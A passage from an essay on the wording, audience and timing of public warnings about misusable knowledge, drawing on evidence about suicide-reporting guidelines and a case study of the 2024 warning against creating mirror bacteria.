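Other doubts are harder to answer. Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr point out in *News for life* that the original researchers judged the change in coverage from their own unsystematic observations. One of the Vienna evaluations found no significant association between clusters of suicides and press reports, though we would expect one if the reports were causing the clusters. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* also notes that the evidence for such guidance at a hotspot came only from Vienna.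 The biggest problem for anyone writing a warning is that the association asked newspapers to stop or minimise their reports as well as to improve them, so the Vienna evidence can't show whether better wording or near-silence saved lives.

Arendt and his colleagues tried a modern version in Germany in 2019. They invited 63 newsrooms to take online training built around a short video, and 22 accepted. The researchers then examined 4,015 articles published between December 2018 and March 2020. About half of the articles gave the method or the place, and only 3% described someone who had come through a suicidal crisis. Reporting improved after the training, and the researchers found what they call "tentative evidence" that suicides fell. But the newsrooms had volunteered, and the study compared the whole country before and after the training, so something else that happened in those months could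 have contributed.

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. The table gives some of the results.

| Outcome after the guidelines | Studies | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that left out the method | 12 | 33% more (15% to 53% more) |
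| Articles without a sensational headline | 12 | 6% more (1% fewer to 13% more) |
| Articles that avoided undue prominence or repetition | 6 | 2% fewer (22% fewer to 12% more) |
| Suicides | 3 | 3% fewer (16% fewer to 11% more) |

Journalists seem more willing to drop a detail than a striking headline. The overall result for suicides is too uncertain to show whether the guidelines save lives, and results differed widely between countries. Austria had the biggest fall, while Canada's guidelines did less well and met opposition from some journalists. Scotti Requena and colleagues reasonably conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm, but that conclusion rests on more than these figures, which are also consistent with an 11% rise in suicides.

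### Do attackers respond in the same way?

There are reasons to expect a weaker effect on attackers. A person in a suicidal crisis may be undecided, and the crisis may pass if nothing makes it worse. Someone who has planned an attack for months can check a newspaper's claim that it would be easy, and may distrust an official who says it would be hard. Much of the guidelines' effect also comes from playing down a person readers might copy, and a warning without details includes no such person.

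The comparison is closest for hoaxers and swindlers, and weakest for a state that can employ scientists to find out what works. No study seems to have tested how attackers respond to different wordings of a warning, and running one ethically would be hard. But even a small effect would justify sober wording, because families lose nothing when the engineer drops "any crook" and "for pennies".

### Choosing the audience

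A private warning works best when a few organisations can protect everyone else, as a software maker can with an automatic update. But those organisations may not respond, as Wein found with the milk-supply paper, so a speaker should set a date after which she will tell more people.

Warning a profession makes sense when many specialists must each change what they do, but the warning can't stay private for long. If each person who hears a secret independently has a 1% chance of passing it on, the chance that it gets out is 18% for a group of 20 and more than 99% for a group of 500. Specialists are also the people best able to carry out a difficult misuse. The FBI, for example, blamed the anthrax letters on a scientist at an army laboratory.

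Sometimes only the public can act on a warning. Only the family can hang up on a cloned voice, and only the picnickers at Bly could have left the balloon bomb alone. In these cases experts can help write the warning, but the public still has to hear it. A speaker may also need the public to put pressure on companies, as Ovadya and Whittlestone argue about voice cloning. That is a weaker reason to publicize a warning, because the speaker can first find out whether the companies will act without publicity.

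### A warning about organisms that don't exist

Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Nobody has made them. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* against making them unless new evidence shows that it would be safe. The 38 scientists feared that immune systems and natural predators would fail to stop such bacteria, which could then spread and kill people, animals and plants.

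Some of these scientists had worked towards making a mirror organism. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a workshop in February 2019 at which some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund early research. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota shared in the resulting grants. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, recalls that no specialist in immunology or infectious disease was there.

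The doubts came from Kevin Esvelt, who wrote the 2018 article on public hazards and was studying the risks with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted leading ecologists and immunologists, and says that something about the danger "was new to every person". Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group, including Adamala, tried to disprove the danger and couldn't.

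The danger had been in print for decades. Chemists at Purdue University mentioned it briefly after another team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and *Wired* magazine raised it in 2010. For anyone who had seen these mentions, the 2024 warning posed mainly an attention hazard by Bostrom's definition. But the earlier mentions had failed to warn the people who needed to know, since scientists went on to seek funding for the work.

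The group widened its audience in stages. Before publishing, its members briefed the White House, American research agencies, the United Nations and several governments. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes. Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that Glass also briefed a committee of synthetic biologists a few weeks early, on condition that they keep it to themselves.

Along with the article, the scientists published a 299-page technical report explaining why they had gone public. The forum post *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* highlighted this explanation. The scientists acknowledged that releasing the report "inevitably draws attention" to something destructive, and that publicity isn't always the best response to a threat. They chose it here for two reasons. First, well-meaning scientists would probably have built mirror bacteria eventually,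 and they couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about. Second, success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, so an attacker would depend on legitimate laboratories and funders to do most of the work first. Warning those laboratories and funders could cut off that help while giving an attacker little that he could use soon.

This is a strong argument, because most of the people who might have created the danger were also best placed to prevent it. They were scattered across several fields and countries, so nobody could have warned them all privately. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* similarly argues that the threat is avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". The argument is weaker for the distant future, when the work may be easier and the warning will still be in print.

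The announcement from JCVI, Glass's institute, carefully described the threat as "not imminent" and the ability to make a mirror bacterium as at least a decade away. Later statements were less guarded. Writing for Think Global Health in 2025, two of the scientists said that once anyone had built a mirror bacterium, removing its safeguards would take "only moderate training in molecular biology", though making one would still need enormous resources. Legislators need to hear the claim about safeguards because it explains why a company's promise of a safe version wouldn't be enough, but it is also the claim most likely to interest an extremist. The geneticist George Church went further, telling *Harvard Magazine* that somebody sufficiently mischievous could already make a start from published work. People who word a warning carefully still can't control what other experts tell reporters.

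### What critics said, and what followed

The best-known critics objected mainly to the timing. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, compared the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. He also thinks mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China says mirror organisms are far beyond present science and anxiety shouldn't guide decisions about research. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that the subject distracts from measurable threats and is starting to resemble "the boy who cried wolf".

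Ellington's comparison is unfair to the scientists' proposal, because they want research on individual mirror molecules to continue for the sake of new medicines. His fear that governments will go further than the scientists asked is harder to dismiss. Researchers already disagree about whether to stop work on a component that could help make both drugs and mirror bacteria. Titus's objection would apply to any early warning. If the danger never appears, the speaker can't prove that her warning prevented it, and people may pay less attention to the next warning.

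The warning had visible effects on defenders. By spring 2025, Think Global Health reported, the two scientists knew of nobody still trying to create mirror life. After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating it. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it wouldn't pay for research leading to a mirror organism. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General issued a brief on the risks. None of this binds a determined laboratory, and Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the drug-design article, told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth". She looks to funders and publishers to enforce it. In July *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) said that prevention was proving harder than people might think. In November *A Policymaker's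 Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research institute RAND, said that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

It is less clear how many people noticed. Ornes describes intense media attention, while Zadeh says that the story drew little interest from the wider public. In October 2025 he attended a session on mirror life at a large synthetic biology gathering in Paris. When the chair polled the audience, about a third said they had read about it extensively, but most had heard the term only briefly or not at all. Because these people had chosen to attend, awareness in the rest of the profession was probably lower. The low public interest may have limited the attention hazard, but the poll suggests that the warning also did not reach many of the scientists it was meant for.

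No attacker is known to have acted on the warning about mirror bacteria. That is only weak evidence that the warning was harmless, because nobody could have built the bacteria in two years anyway.

### Before, after a fix or after an attack

Ovadya and Whittlestone give a reason to warn early that applies to voice cloning as well as to bacteria. Once a technology is easy to use and has proved profitable for attackers, it is very hard to take back, an effect they call the "access ratchet". A warning has to come early to influence what people build rather than only help them cope with it. Warning early is most attractive when attackers can't act for years and defenders can use that time. If defenders have nothing to do with it, the warning just gives attackers longer to think about the misuse.

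Waiting for a fix before giving a warning is safer when the fix is on its way and will protect people who never hear of the problem. A bank that is about to add a second check should normally finish before anyone announces that cloned voices can get into its accounts. But if the bank keeps postponing the work, or no remedy exists, waiting for a fix means not warning anyone at all.

A warning issued after an attack gives attackers less new information, and frightened people are more willing to take precautions, but by then somebody has already suffered. Whoever issues the warning also has to decide what to say about the attack's results. Attackers may drop a method if they can't tell whether it is worth using, so a bank could tell customers how to recognise a cloned voice without revealing that the last swindler stole $50,000. It should still give the figure to the police and its regulator,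 who need it to decide how much protection to demand and might otherwise never learn how badly the bank had failed.
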